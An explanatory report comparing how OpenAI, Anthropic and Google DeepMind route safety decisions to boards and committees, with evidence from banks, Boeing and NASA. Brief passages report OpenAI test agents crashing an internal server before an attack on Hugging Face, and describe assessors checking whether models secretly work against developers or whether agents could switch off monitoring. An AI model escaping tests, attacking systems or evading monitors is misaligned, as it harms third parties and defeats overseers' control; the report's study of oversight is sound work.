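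California and Delaware got a say in this arrangement because their attorneys general could have obstructed OpenAI's plan to restructure. The company is based in San Francisco and incorporated in Delaware. In September 2025 the two attorneys general told OpenAI that it and its industry were "not where they need to be" on safety, according to The San Francisco Standard's *California puts OpenAI on notice about ‘serious concerns’ with ChatGPT’s safety* (2025). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said he would let OpenAI work out how to make ChatGPT safer.

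The agreements that followed in October were more specific about who should decide. OpenAI's business became a public benefit corporation (a company with a stated public purpose alongside profit) controlled by the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation. When the corporation's directors decide on safety and security, they may consider only OpenAI's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, not shareholders' financial interests. The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the nonprofit's board and can require the corporation to reduce a risk, if necessary by halting a release.

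On paper, this makes the committee's advice binding. The coalition Not For Private Gain doubts that the committee has the independence and resources to use its power well. In September 2026 it wrote that every nonprofit director except Kolter had also sat on the corporation's board, so the directors were mostly overseeing themselves. OpenAI had until late October to appoint a second director who would sit only on the nonprofit's board. It had recently added two people to both boards, each of whom ran a company that was a significant OpenAI customer. The coalition also found no public sign that the part-time committee had any staff of its own.

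Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, joined the nonprofit's board and the committee that month. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that neither OpenAI nor the rest of the industry was on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put that risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over three years, and stressed that the estimates were subjective. Executives will find his expertise hard to dismiss. He may also be the second nonprofit-only director that the agreements require, since his statement mentions only the nonprofit's board.

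Expertise doesn't help if the committee hears about a problem too late. On 27 June 2026, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity by AI agents to a cybersecurity test, but advised that stopping the test "was not required". On 4 July, the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched the server and resumed the tests on 7 July, four days before the attack on Hugging Face began. It is unclear whether anyone told the committee about these earlier failures.

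The committee's remit covers model development as well as release, so it could presumably have intervened. But each of these decisions concerned an internal test, and the people who made them may not have seen a reason to involve the board. OpenAI could reduce this problem by listing the events that staff must report to the committee, such as any agent leaving its test environment.

The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) reports that California's November lawsuit names as defendants both the business and the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit responsible for overseeing safety.

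### Anthropic's officer and trust

Anthropic gives more of the decision to one person. Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company handles catastrophic risks, a Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive approve the company's assessment of a model's risks. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust receive the assessment. The officer is also responsible for telling the board about serious breaches of the policy.

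Two people have to approve the assessment, so an officer who refuses can hold up a decision, which OpenAI's advisory group can't do. Jared Kaplan, who took the post in October 2024, is also a co-founder and the chief science officer. He has the standing to resist the chief executive, but he also helps lead the research he is supposed to check.

The trust's main power is to appoint a growing share of Anthropic's directors, eventually a majority. Its trustees, who have no financial stake in the company, have used this power several times, for example to appoint Jay Kreps in 2024 and Reed Hastings in 2025. The trustees can't veto a launch themselves, so to stop one they would have to rely on directors they had already chosen. A large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

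No public account describes the officer or the trust stopping a launch that the chief executive wanted. In May 2025, Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 under the policy because it couldn't rule out that the model would help someone make a weapon, but there is no sign that anyone in senior leadership opposed the decision.

The policy has also become less strict. The third version, in force since February 2026, relies on regular risk reports and safety roadmaps. It weakens the earlier promise to pause development when safeguards are inadequate by letting Anthropic continue if pausing would make it fall behind competitors. An officer can hold executives to a written rule, but has a weaker case when the rule lets them take competition into account.

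### Google DeepMind's councils

Google DeepMind relies on councils of senior staff. Its Frontier Safety Framework sets warning levels for dangerous abilities. When a model reaches one, a governance body must review the plan for dealing with the risk. This body may be the DeepMind AGI Safety Council, the Responsibility and Safety Council or a Google council for trust and safety compliance. For the most serious risks, Google promises to release the model only after the appropriate body finds the safety case adequate.

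This gives a council something close to a veto, but it is hard to tell which council decides in a given case or which executive can overrule it. The councils are also internal, so a refusal doesn't automatically reach Alphabet's directors. DeepMind spent years negotiating for a separate legal structure to get more distance from its parent, but Google ended those talks in 2021.

| Company | Who decides | Who may overrule the decision | Known use of the power |
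|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Chief executive or a delegate, after hearing the advisory group | Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release, and the board | Two formal requests to delay a model |
| Anthropic | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Board, whose members the trust helps to choose | The trust has appointed directors; no known veto of a launch |
| Google DeepMind | One of several internal councils | Unclear, but presumably senior Google executives | No known veto by a council |

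### The board crisis of November 2023

OpenAI's directors had already used a board's strongest power. On 17 November 2023, four of them dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with the board. The nonprofit controlled the whole company at the time, investors had no vote, and nobody seriously disputed the directors' authority to dismiss him.

The directors could not make Altman's removal last. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered to hire him and any colleagues who followed him, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. Many employees also stood to make money from a planned sale of their shares, which the crisis endangered. Within five days Altman had agreed to return. Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Ilya Sutskever, three of the directors who had voted to remove him, left the board.

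The directors had also given staff very little explanation. Some employees might have supported the board if it had published examples of what Altman had withheld. That is hard to know, because loyalty to Altman and the value of the shares would still have given employees reasons to oppose the board.

The law firm WilmerHale, which the new board hired to investigate, found that a breakdown in trust, not concerns about product safety, had led to Altman's dismissal. It also found that the directors had acted within their discretion but that his conduct did not require his removal.

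Safety reviews were part of the breakdown in trust, though. The Wall Street Journal later reported that Altman told the board in 2022 that an internal safety panel had approved three changes to GPT-4. Toner asked for the paperwork and found that the panel had approved only one. If that account is right, the directors could check management's claim only because one of them asked for documents. A reviewer who reported directly to the board could have told them.

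The crisis also suggests why narrower powers may be easier to use. Delaying one model for two weeks doesn't threaten employees' jobs or the company's value, which gives far fewer people a reason to fight the committee. Kolter's two delays appear to have caused no revolt. But if a committee blocked the release of OpenAI's most valuable model for a year, employees and investors might put the directors under similar pressure.

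### European rules that protect an adviser

Some European laws set a reporting line. Article 38 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires many organisations that handle personal data to involve a data protection officer early in any relevant issue. The officer "shall directly report to the highest management level". The organisation may not tell the officer how to do the job, or dismiss or penalise them for doing it.

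The officer can hold another job as long as the two don't conflict. In 2020 Belgium's data protection authority fined the telecoms company Proximus €50,000 because its officer also headed compliance, risk management and audit. The EU's Court of Justice later ruled that an officer has a conflict of interest if their other duties include deciding why and how the organisation uses personal data. A similar rule for AI safety would make it hard for a head of research to approve the safety of their department's models.

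Under Article 41 of the Digital Services Act, online platforms and search engines that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and have been designated by the European Commission must have a compliance function that is "independent from their operational functions" and has "sufficient authority, stature and resources". The head of this function reports directly to the management body, usually the board, and can warn it about risks to users. The company can't remove the head without that body's prior approval.

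Independent auditors check every year whether a platform has met these and other duties, and the platform must publish their report. A chief executive who wanted to remove a troublesome compliance head would therefore need the board's agreement and might have to explain the decision to an auditor.

Neither law gives the adviser a veto. A data protection officer can advise against a product, and the company can launch it anyway. European data protection authorities recommend that the company write down its reasons when it does, which gives a regulator a record to use if the officer turns out to be right.

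The compliance head may also not report to the board that matters most. Meta's Irish subsidiary is the legal provider of Facebook in the EU, so the compliance head can satisfy Article 41 by reporting to that subsidiary's directors. Mark Zuckerberg makes many of the important decisions in California. Fines on the subsidiary can make its directors care about European law, but the directors have little control over a product that engineers elsewhere have already built.

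### Rules for AI developers

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI prescribes more of a company's structure than any other law or code written for advanced AI. Companies that sign its safety chapter must divide responsibility for severe risks among those who manage the risks, those who support and monitor that work, and those who check it. A board or another suitably independent body must oversee the process.

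The code also calls for independent outside evaluators to test many of the most capable models. A company can skip this if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if the company has searched properly and found no qualified evaluator. Signing the code is voluntary, but the underlying duties in the AI Act are mandatory, so a company that refuses to sign has to show in some other way that it meets them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, but Meta refused.

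OpenAI fitted such a rule into its existing structure with its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet the European code and California's law. For EU purposes, the board of OpenAI Ireland Limited oversees severe risks. Important changes to the framework go to that board and to the Safety and Security Committee. As at Meta, a subsidiary's directors have the formal role, and it is unclear whether they could stop a training run in the United States.

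California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is mainly a disclosure law. The largest developers must publish a safety framework, report on new models before release and tell the state about serious incidents. They must also describe their internal governance and use of outside assessors, but the law doesn't prescribe a reporting line or require an audit. A company could state that its head of product makes every decision and still comply with this part of the law.

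The law does create one direct connection to the board. Large developers must give staff who work on catastrophic risks a way to raise concerns anonymously. At least once a quarter, the company must share these concerns and its responses with its officers and directors, except anyone accused in the complaint. Directors then can't easily claim they didn't know about a concern, but this requirement doesn't oblige them to act on it.

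Disclosure can also make voluntary promises enforceable, because California can seek penalties of up to $1 million when a large developer breaks its published framework. Not For Private Gain argues that OpenAI responded by promising less. In the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI commits to working with outside evaluators, when available, on certain launches, but in the document it wrote to comply with the California law, it says only that it "may solicit and obtain input" from outside experts. The new document refers readers to the older one for details of who decides on launches.

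OpenAI (2026) describes the older framework as the foundation of its approach, including practices that go beyond legal requirements. That is a reasonable explanation for having two documents, but it also means that some of the strongest promises may be the hardest to enforce. A company has good reason to promise less when it knows regulators will hold it to everything it writes.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and, after amendments, closely follows California's SB 53. It requires developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours. Both laws let developers choose their own reporting lines.

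Illinois's SB 315 adds independent audits to this kind of disclosure. An auditor would check whether the company ran the test it had promised, gave the result to the right people and added the safeguards that its plan required. For judging whether advice is binding, an audit is more useful than a test of a model's dangerous abilities, such as helping with a cyberattack, because the audit can reveal that a company overruled its own reviewers.

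Members of Congress have also proposed independent security audits for the most powerful models, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. But the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warned that third-party audits in a proposed framework would rely on methods and certified assessors that did not yet exist. If a law sets an early deadline, companies may hire auditors who can check only whether the paperwork is complete.

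### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Donald Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It asks each company for four layers of control. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces the main clauses:

- Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release.
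- An internal team, which the company must "empower", checks that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
- The company must "designate an independent committee of the board of directors" to receive reports from the internal teams and from the outside assessors.

The board committee receives reports from both internal teams and outside assessors. If an internal team writes that monitoring works well but an outside assessor finds that agents can switch it off, the directors can see the contradiction. A manager who wanted to hide the problem would have to influence both reports. Besides being told about problems, the committee must make sure that the company fixes them.

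OpenAI already has a committee that could do this. Google's internal councils would not be enough on their own, because the clause requires directors. At xAI, much would depend on how "independent" is defined, because a director can have no job at the company and still owe the seat to Elon Musk.

The accord is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding", but it creates no new regulatory requirements, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Business Standard's *US AI accord* says it names no common auditor or single testing method. The companies plan to meet and agree on standards themselves. The signatories accept that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops.

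A public promise can still have legal consequences. The Associated Press reported that California's case against OpenAI rests partly on the claim that the company's statements about safety were deceptive. If a court accepts that argument, a company that signed the accord and then ignored its outside assessor might face a similar claim. Until then, breaking the promise would mostly damage a company's reputation.

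### The assessors inside OpenAI

OpenAI has worked with outside evaluators for years. On 16 November 2026 it signed agreements for its first embedded assessments, in which outside assessors (Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire) work with its internal models and systems, and linked them to the accord. The October letter from its three dismissed safety researchers had called for safety checks by organisations independent of the company. OpenAI told the Wall Street Journal it fully agreed with the letter's recommendations, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın işten çıkardığı araştırmacılardan yapay zekada güvenlik denetimi çağrısı*.

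ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes what each firm will do. Apollo will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a form of training that rewards a model for successful actions. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire will analyse what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

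The assessors get access to material that outsiders rarely see, including unreleased models, training data and monitoring records. This is a real improvement on testing a finished product through the interface customers use, but it falls well short of the employee-level access that Altman promised in September.

thezvi set out several of the restrictions. Apollo has six people for four months, and Transluce has six weeks and can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. METR had proposed a broader survey of misbehaviour than OpenAI accepted. Apollo can't publish something it learned from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

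That last rule gives Apollo some protection, because OpenAI can't silently remove an inconvenient finding. OpenAI may ask Apollo to cut confidential information, but not a result that just makes the company look bad. OpenAI can still ignore Apollo's advice, but the arrangement resembles a second reporting line to the public, so others may learn that it did.

Critics think the assessors will miss too much. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Employees who are not on an approved list can contact Apollo's assessors, but the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also quotes Tomek Korbak, one of the dismissed researchers, who accused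 the company of trying to "quietly walk back" Altman's promise.

The restriction on conversations is probably the most serious, because someone whose manager rejected a safety warning may want to tell an assessor without the company knowing. OpenAI dismissed Korbak over his communication with METR, which gives other employees a reason to be careful even if the dismissal was justified.

OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It said assessors could ask to speak to people not on the list and had a way to get official statements about things they learned informally. The company has legitimate secrets to protect, and giving dozens of outsiders access to every internal message would create security risks, but it could still allow confidential interviews about safety.

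None of these assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety procedures. An assessor could find a flaw in a model without learning that an internal reviewer had reported the same flaw months earlier. OpenAI and Transluce plan another assessment of about eight weeks in early 2027. It would include information on how test results affect release decisions.

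## What have other industries measured about reporting lines?

No AI company appears to have published a comparison of its product decisions before and after a safety or ethics team changed managers. The research that Deng and colleagues reviewed consists mostly of interviews. There is more evidence from banks and aircraft makers. Economists have compared dozens of banks with different kinds of risk officer, and an official panel has examined what happened after Boeing moved its safety staff.

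### Risk officers in the financial crisis

A bank's chief risk officer tracks how much the bank could lose on its loans and trades, and sometimes has to object to highly profitable business. Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012), in *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*, asked whether it mattered who this officer reported to. They collected the reporting lines from US banks' public filings for 2006, the last full year before the crisis, and compared the banks' results over 2007 and 2008. Only 85 banks, most of them large, disclosed enough detail. Shares in those banks lost an average of 26% between July 2007 and December 2008.

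The table gives the differences from other banks after Aebi and colleagues adjusted for size, capital, type of business and other characteristics. The ranges come from several versions of the calculation.

| Position of the chief risk officer in 2006 | Banks | Difference in stock return | Difference in return on equity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports to the board | 7 | 24 to 33 percentage points higher | 7 to 10 points higher |
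| Reports to the chief executive | 6 | 28 to 37 points lower | 12 to 17 points lower |
| Sits on the executive board | 31 | Not significant | Not significant |

If a bank with neither reporting line lost 26%, the smallest of these estimates imply that a similar bank would have lost about 2% if its risk officer reported to the board, and 54% if the risk officer reported to the chief executive. Aebi and colleagues had expected a pattern like this. They think a chief executive who wants growth may neglect a risk officer's warnings, and they recommend that both report to the board.

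These differences are very large, but they depend on 13 banks. The reporting line also can't easily explain why the six banks did worse than the rest. Aebi and colleagues note that before the crisis most banks had no chief risk officer, only a head of risk who usually reported to the finance chief and had no influence on strategy. If access to senior management helps, banks whose risk officer reported to the chief executive should have done better than banks with only a head of risk.

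One possible explanation is that banks appointed a senior risk officer because they were already moving into riskier business. All six of these officers sat on their bank's executive board. In the wider sample of 372 banks, those with a risk officer on the executive board were larger, more diversified and less well capitalised. Aebi and colleagues adjusted for these characteristics but couldn't adjust for how cautious a bank's directors were.

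The researchers recorded the reporting lines in 2006, so the losses of 2007 and 2008 can't have caused them. But careful directors might have both asked for a direct line to the risk officer and kept the bank out of trouble in other ways. To separate the effect of the reporting line from the effect of careful directors, the researchers needed something that had pushed some banks towards one reporting line without otherwise affecting their results, and they write that nothing suitable existed. One of the three researchers, Gabriele Sabato, worked in risk management at the Royal Bank of Scotland, so he knew the job well but also had a professional interest in its status.

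In the same data, merely having a board risk committee didn't distinguish the banks that did well. In one version of the calculation, having a committee went with a stock return 31 points lower, while each meeting a year went with a return about 5 points higher. A committee would have had to meet six or seven times a year to offset the lower return, and the average committee met four times. Frequent meetings may simply be a sign that directors cared about risk.

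### Rank, pay and active directors

Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, studied the strength of the risk office more broadly. They covered 72 bank holding companies that together held 78% of the assets in the US banking system in 2007, and scored each one for every year from 1994 to 2009. The score combined six facts:

- whether the bank had a chief risk officer
- whether that person was an executive officer
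- whether that person was among the five best-paid executives
- how the risk officer's pay compared with the chief executive's
- whether any independent director on the board's risk committee had worked in finance
- whether the committee met more often than average

The score leaves out who the risk officer reported to, so it measures rank, pay and the attention of directors.

Ellul and Yerramilli measured each bank's tail risk, the average fall in its share price on its worst 5% of trading days each year. Tail risk averaged 4.7% over the whole period. A bank whose score was one standard deviation higher (a typical difference between banks) had a tail risk 5% to 13% lower the following year, which would reduce a fall of 4.7% to between 4.4% and 4.1%. During the crisis, banks that had scored well beforehand also had fewer bad loans and higher profits.

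This is better evidence than a comparison of 13 banks, and the size of the effect is more believable. But Ellul and Yerramilli had the same worry about causation. A cautious culture might lead a bank both to take fewer risks and to pay its risk officer well, in which case copying the pay would achieve little.

Ellul and Yerramilli tested this in two ways. First, they found that the banks that suffered most in the 1998 Russian financial crisis did not strengthen their risk offices more than others did afterwards, which suggests that a bank's attitude to risk is hard to change even after a large loss. Second, they predicted each bank's score from how much other banks of similar size had strengthened their risk offices between 1998 and 2000. A bank's own caution shouldn't affect what its peers did, and the predicted scores were still associated with lower tail risk. The test isn't perfect, since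 banks of similar size may face similar pressures from regulators and investors. Ellul and Yerramilli conclude that strong risk offices and shared caution probably both matter, and that the two are very difficult to separate.

It is also unclear which part of a strong risk office a company should copy. When the researchers followed the same banks over time and tested only two measures, the risk officer's relative pay and the quality of board oversight, neither was significantly related to tail risk. Banks with strong risk offices had higher stock returns only during the crisis, which may be one reason such offices are hard to defend in good times.

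### When the law required a risk officer

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 let researchers avoid some of these problems, because it required large banks to appoint risk officers whether or not the banks were cautious. Listed banks with at least $10 billion in assets needed a board risk committee, and those with at least $50 billion also needed a chief risk officer.

Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues (2019), in *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk*, compared changes in risk at banks that Dodd-Frank required to add a risk committee or risk officer with changes at banks that already complied. For risk committees, they also compared banks just above the law's size threshold with banks just below it. In *What Dodd-Frank Tells Us About the Impact of Risk Oversight Functions*, a 2023 summary for the CLS Blue Sky Blog, they report results from 120 versions of the calculation. The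 new committee or officer was associated with significantly lower risk in 3% of them and significantly higher risk in 14%. The other 83% showed no significant difference.

The earlier working paper found that bank risk fell after Congress passed the law, but that the committees and officers didn't cause the fall among banks near the size thresholds. A bank that appointed its first risk officer in 2012 and compared the years before and after would probably have credited the officer with an improvement that was happening anyway. An AI company that moves its safety team during a year of new laws and public scandals could easily make the same mistake.

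This is the strongest evidence against expecting much from creating a new post or committee. It doesn't settle whether reporting lines matter, because the researchers tested whether a bank had the post or committee, not whom the officer reported to. The affected banks had also gone without one until a law required it. Some may have treated the requirement as a nuisance and appointed someone with little power. A company that chose to strengthen its safety office might get a better result, either because it would give the office real authority or because it was already more careful.

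Lower risk may be the wrong test of a risk committee. Stulz, Tompkins and colleagues, in *Why Do Bank Boards Have Risk Committees?*, also found that setting up a committee doesn't reduce a bank's risk on average, but they argue that a committee can still be valuable. Banks make money by taking risks, so a good committee might help directors understand a risk and then accept it. By the same reasoning, an AI safety office could do its job well and still approve most launches.

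Banks with both a risk committee and a chief risk officer can still suffer large losses. JPMorgan Chase had both when it lost $6 billion on a flawed trading strategy in 2012, as Bank Director's *Do Risk Committees and Chief Risk Officers Make Banks Safer?* (2012) pointed out.

### Boeing's safety staff

Boeing is a closer comparison in one respect, because its safety staff review a product before customers use it. The US aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), lets Boeing employees do some of its certification work, such as approving designs and witnessing tests. The unit that does this has more than 1,000 people, who act for the regulator while on Boeing's payroll.

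After two 737 MAX crashes, in 2018 and 2019, Boeing changed who managed its safety staff. In 2021 it created the post of Chief Aerospace Safety Officer, who reported to the chief engineer. It also separated the certification unit's management and the airplane safety organisation from the design engineers and the business units. A year later it added a neutral ombudsperson whom members of the certification unit could ask for help.

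Congress had ordered an outside review of such arrangements, which an expert panel delivered in 2024 as the FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes*. The panel read more than 4,000 pages of Boeing documents, used seven surveys and held over 250 interviews. It judged that the new structure gave managers fewer opportunities to interfere with certification staff or retaliate against them. But it found that retaliation was still possible, particularly through salaries and the ranking that decides whom Boeing furloughs. An engineer who reports to a different boss from the designers might therefore still worry that delaying an aircraft will affect their pay.

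Investigations of safety complaints at Boeing had a similar weakness. Managers who controlled pay, promotions and discipline usually ran them, sometimes within their own chain of command, according to Skift's *Boeing's Safety Culture Falls Short, FAA Expert Panel Says*.

Safety also counted for little in executives' pay. The panel calculated that product safety accounted for about 4% of Boeing's annual incentive award for 2022. Boeing tracked how many employees completed its safety training but did not check what they had learned.

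The panel reported that Boeing's human factors specialists, who design cockpits around what pilots can reliably do, lost influence as the company reorganised, decentralised, downsized and moved its headquarters. They had previously worked closely together in the Seattle area, and the panel called their earlier work the gold standard. Boeing told the panel that it was rebuilding the group. Several things changed at once, so decentralisation may not have been the main cause, but the example fits the worry that dispersed specialists lose influence.

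The FAA announced in September 2024 that it agreed with all 53 of the panel's recommendations (FAA web page, *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)*, 2024). Of these, 44 were for Boeing alone, and the FAA said it was tracking each one.

The panel's findings are expert judgements. It didn't count cases of retaliation before and after 2021 or estimate whether the new structure had made aircraft safer, and Congress hadn't asked it to investigate particular accidents. But it had far better access than any outsider has had to the structure of an AI company, and its findings on salaries suggest that moving a team under a new executive can leave some of the most important pressures in place.

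### NASA after Columbia

In 2003 the space shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth, killing seven astronauts. Foam from the fuel tank had damaged a wing during launch. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board called for an independent technical authority that would own the shuttle's technical requirements and rule on any exceptions to them. The authority was to get its money directly from NASA headquarters and have no responsibility for schedule or cost. This would stop a programme manager who was behind schedule from pressuring the engineers by cutting their budget.

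NASA gave its chief engineer this kind of authority. Soon after, in June 2006, the chief engineer and the head of safety both recommended against launching Discovery because foam could still come off parts of the tank. NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them. Neither appealed, partly because the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if the shuttle was damaged. Discovery flew in July and returned safely.

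One safe flight doesn't show that Griffin was right. Separate funding and a direct line to the top can make a difference even when the adviser is overruled. In this case, both objections reached Griffin before the launch, and he had to take responsibility for rejecting them.

### Tools that managers use

In *How do risk managers become influential?* (2015), Hall, Mikes and Millo questioned the assumption behind all of this, that influence comes mainly from a person's position. They spent five years studying how risk managers at two banks in Britain built relationships with decision-makers and adopted, used and adapted tools, a process the researchers call toolmaking.

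They describe a company as an internal marketplace in which specialists compete for managers' attention. A risk manager gets more of that attention by providing a tool that managers use in their own decisions. For example, if a lending manager checks a loss forecast every week to decide which loans to approve, whoever built the forecast influences those decisions without having to attend the meetings or win an argument.

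AI companies have similar opportunities. *Making the Right Thing* (2025) examined how practitioners choose among early ideas for AI products. When they discussed ethical risks together with commercial criteria, the risks often took precedence, and they rejected some ideas mainly on ethical grounds. They also assessed several ideas at once, so they could keep and refine the less risky ones. This is probably easier to accept than having the only idea rejected.

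A tool can't fully replace authority, because product teams can ignore it, as Ahlawat and colleagues found with fairness measurements. Two banks are also too few to show how often toolmaking works, and a risk manager may need some standing before anyone will try the tool. But Hall and colleagues offer one explanation for why two offices with the same reporting line can have very different influence. A study that records only the reporting line would miss it.

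### What carries over to AI products

The bank studies relied on outcomes that researchers could measure the same way at every bank. Every listed bank has a share price, and bad loans eventually appear in its accounts. AI companies have no agreed measure of harm, and the number of incidents a company counts depends on how hard it looks for them. A repeat of the work by Aebi and colleagues with AI developers would also have only a handful of large companies to compare.

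Share prices would be a poor substitute because when an AI safety officer prevents a chatbot from harming a teenager, most of the benefit goes to people outside the company. A bank's own shareholders benefit when its risk officer prevents a bad trade, so the directors who represent them have good reason to listen. Reporting to the board might therefore help less at an AI company than it seems to have helped at banks, unless lawsuits or a legal duty make directors care about people outside the company.

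Certification weakens the comparison with Boeing. An airline can't fly passengers in a new type of aircraft until the regulator has certified it, so a certification engineer who refuses to approve a design is using the regulator's authority. In the United States, no regulator certifies general-purpose AI models before release, so a safety researcher who objects usually has only the authority the company grants. If Boeing's staff were vulnerable even with a regulator's backing, staff at an AI company are probably more vulnerable.

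AI companies reorganise and release products quickly, which makes it harder to measure the effect of any one reporting structure. Aebi and colleagues could record a bank's reporting line in 2006 and follow the results for 18 months. OpenAI and Google have both reorganised their safety teams repeatedly since 2024, and a model may be replaced before researchers can collect 18 months of results. Fast releases also leave less time for an objection to pass up a long reporting line, so early access may matter more for AI models than for an aircraft that takes years to develop.

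However, frequent releases produce many more decisions to study. A large AI company could run a better test than the banks did by changing the reporting line in only some of its product groups. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it moves the advisers for half of its groups to a new manager. In those groups, the share of recommendations that product teams accept rises from 40% to 60%. In the other groups, it rises from 40% to 55%. A before-and-after comparison would put the new manager's effect at 20 percentage points, but 15 of those probably came from something that affected the whole company, so the estimated effect is 5 points.

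The company would need a lot of cases to trust that estimate. With 200 recommendations in each half before the change and 200 after it, the margin of error would be about 14 points either way, so a 5-point difference could easily be due to chance. With 1,600 instead of 200, the margin would be just under 5 points. A company that reviews as many products as Microsoft does could collect enough within a year or two. It would still have to check that the advisers hadn't started asking for less.
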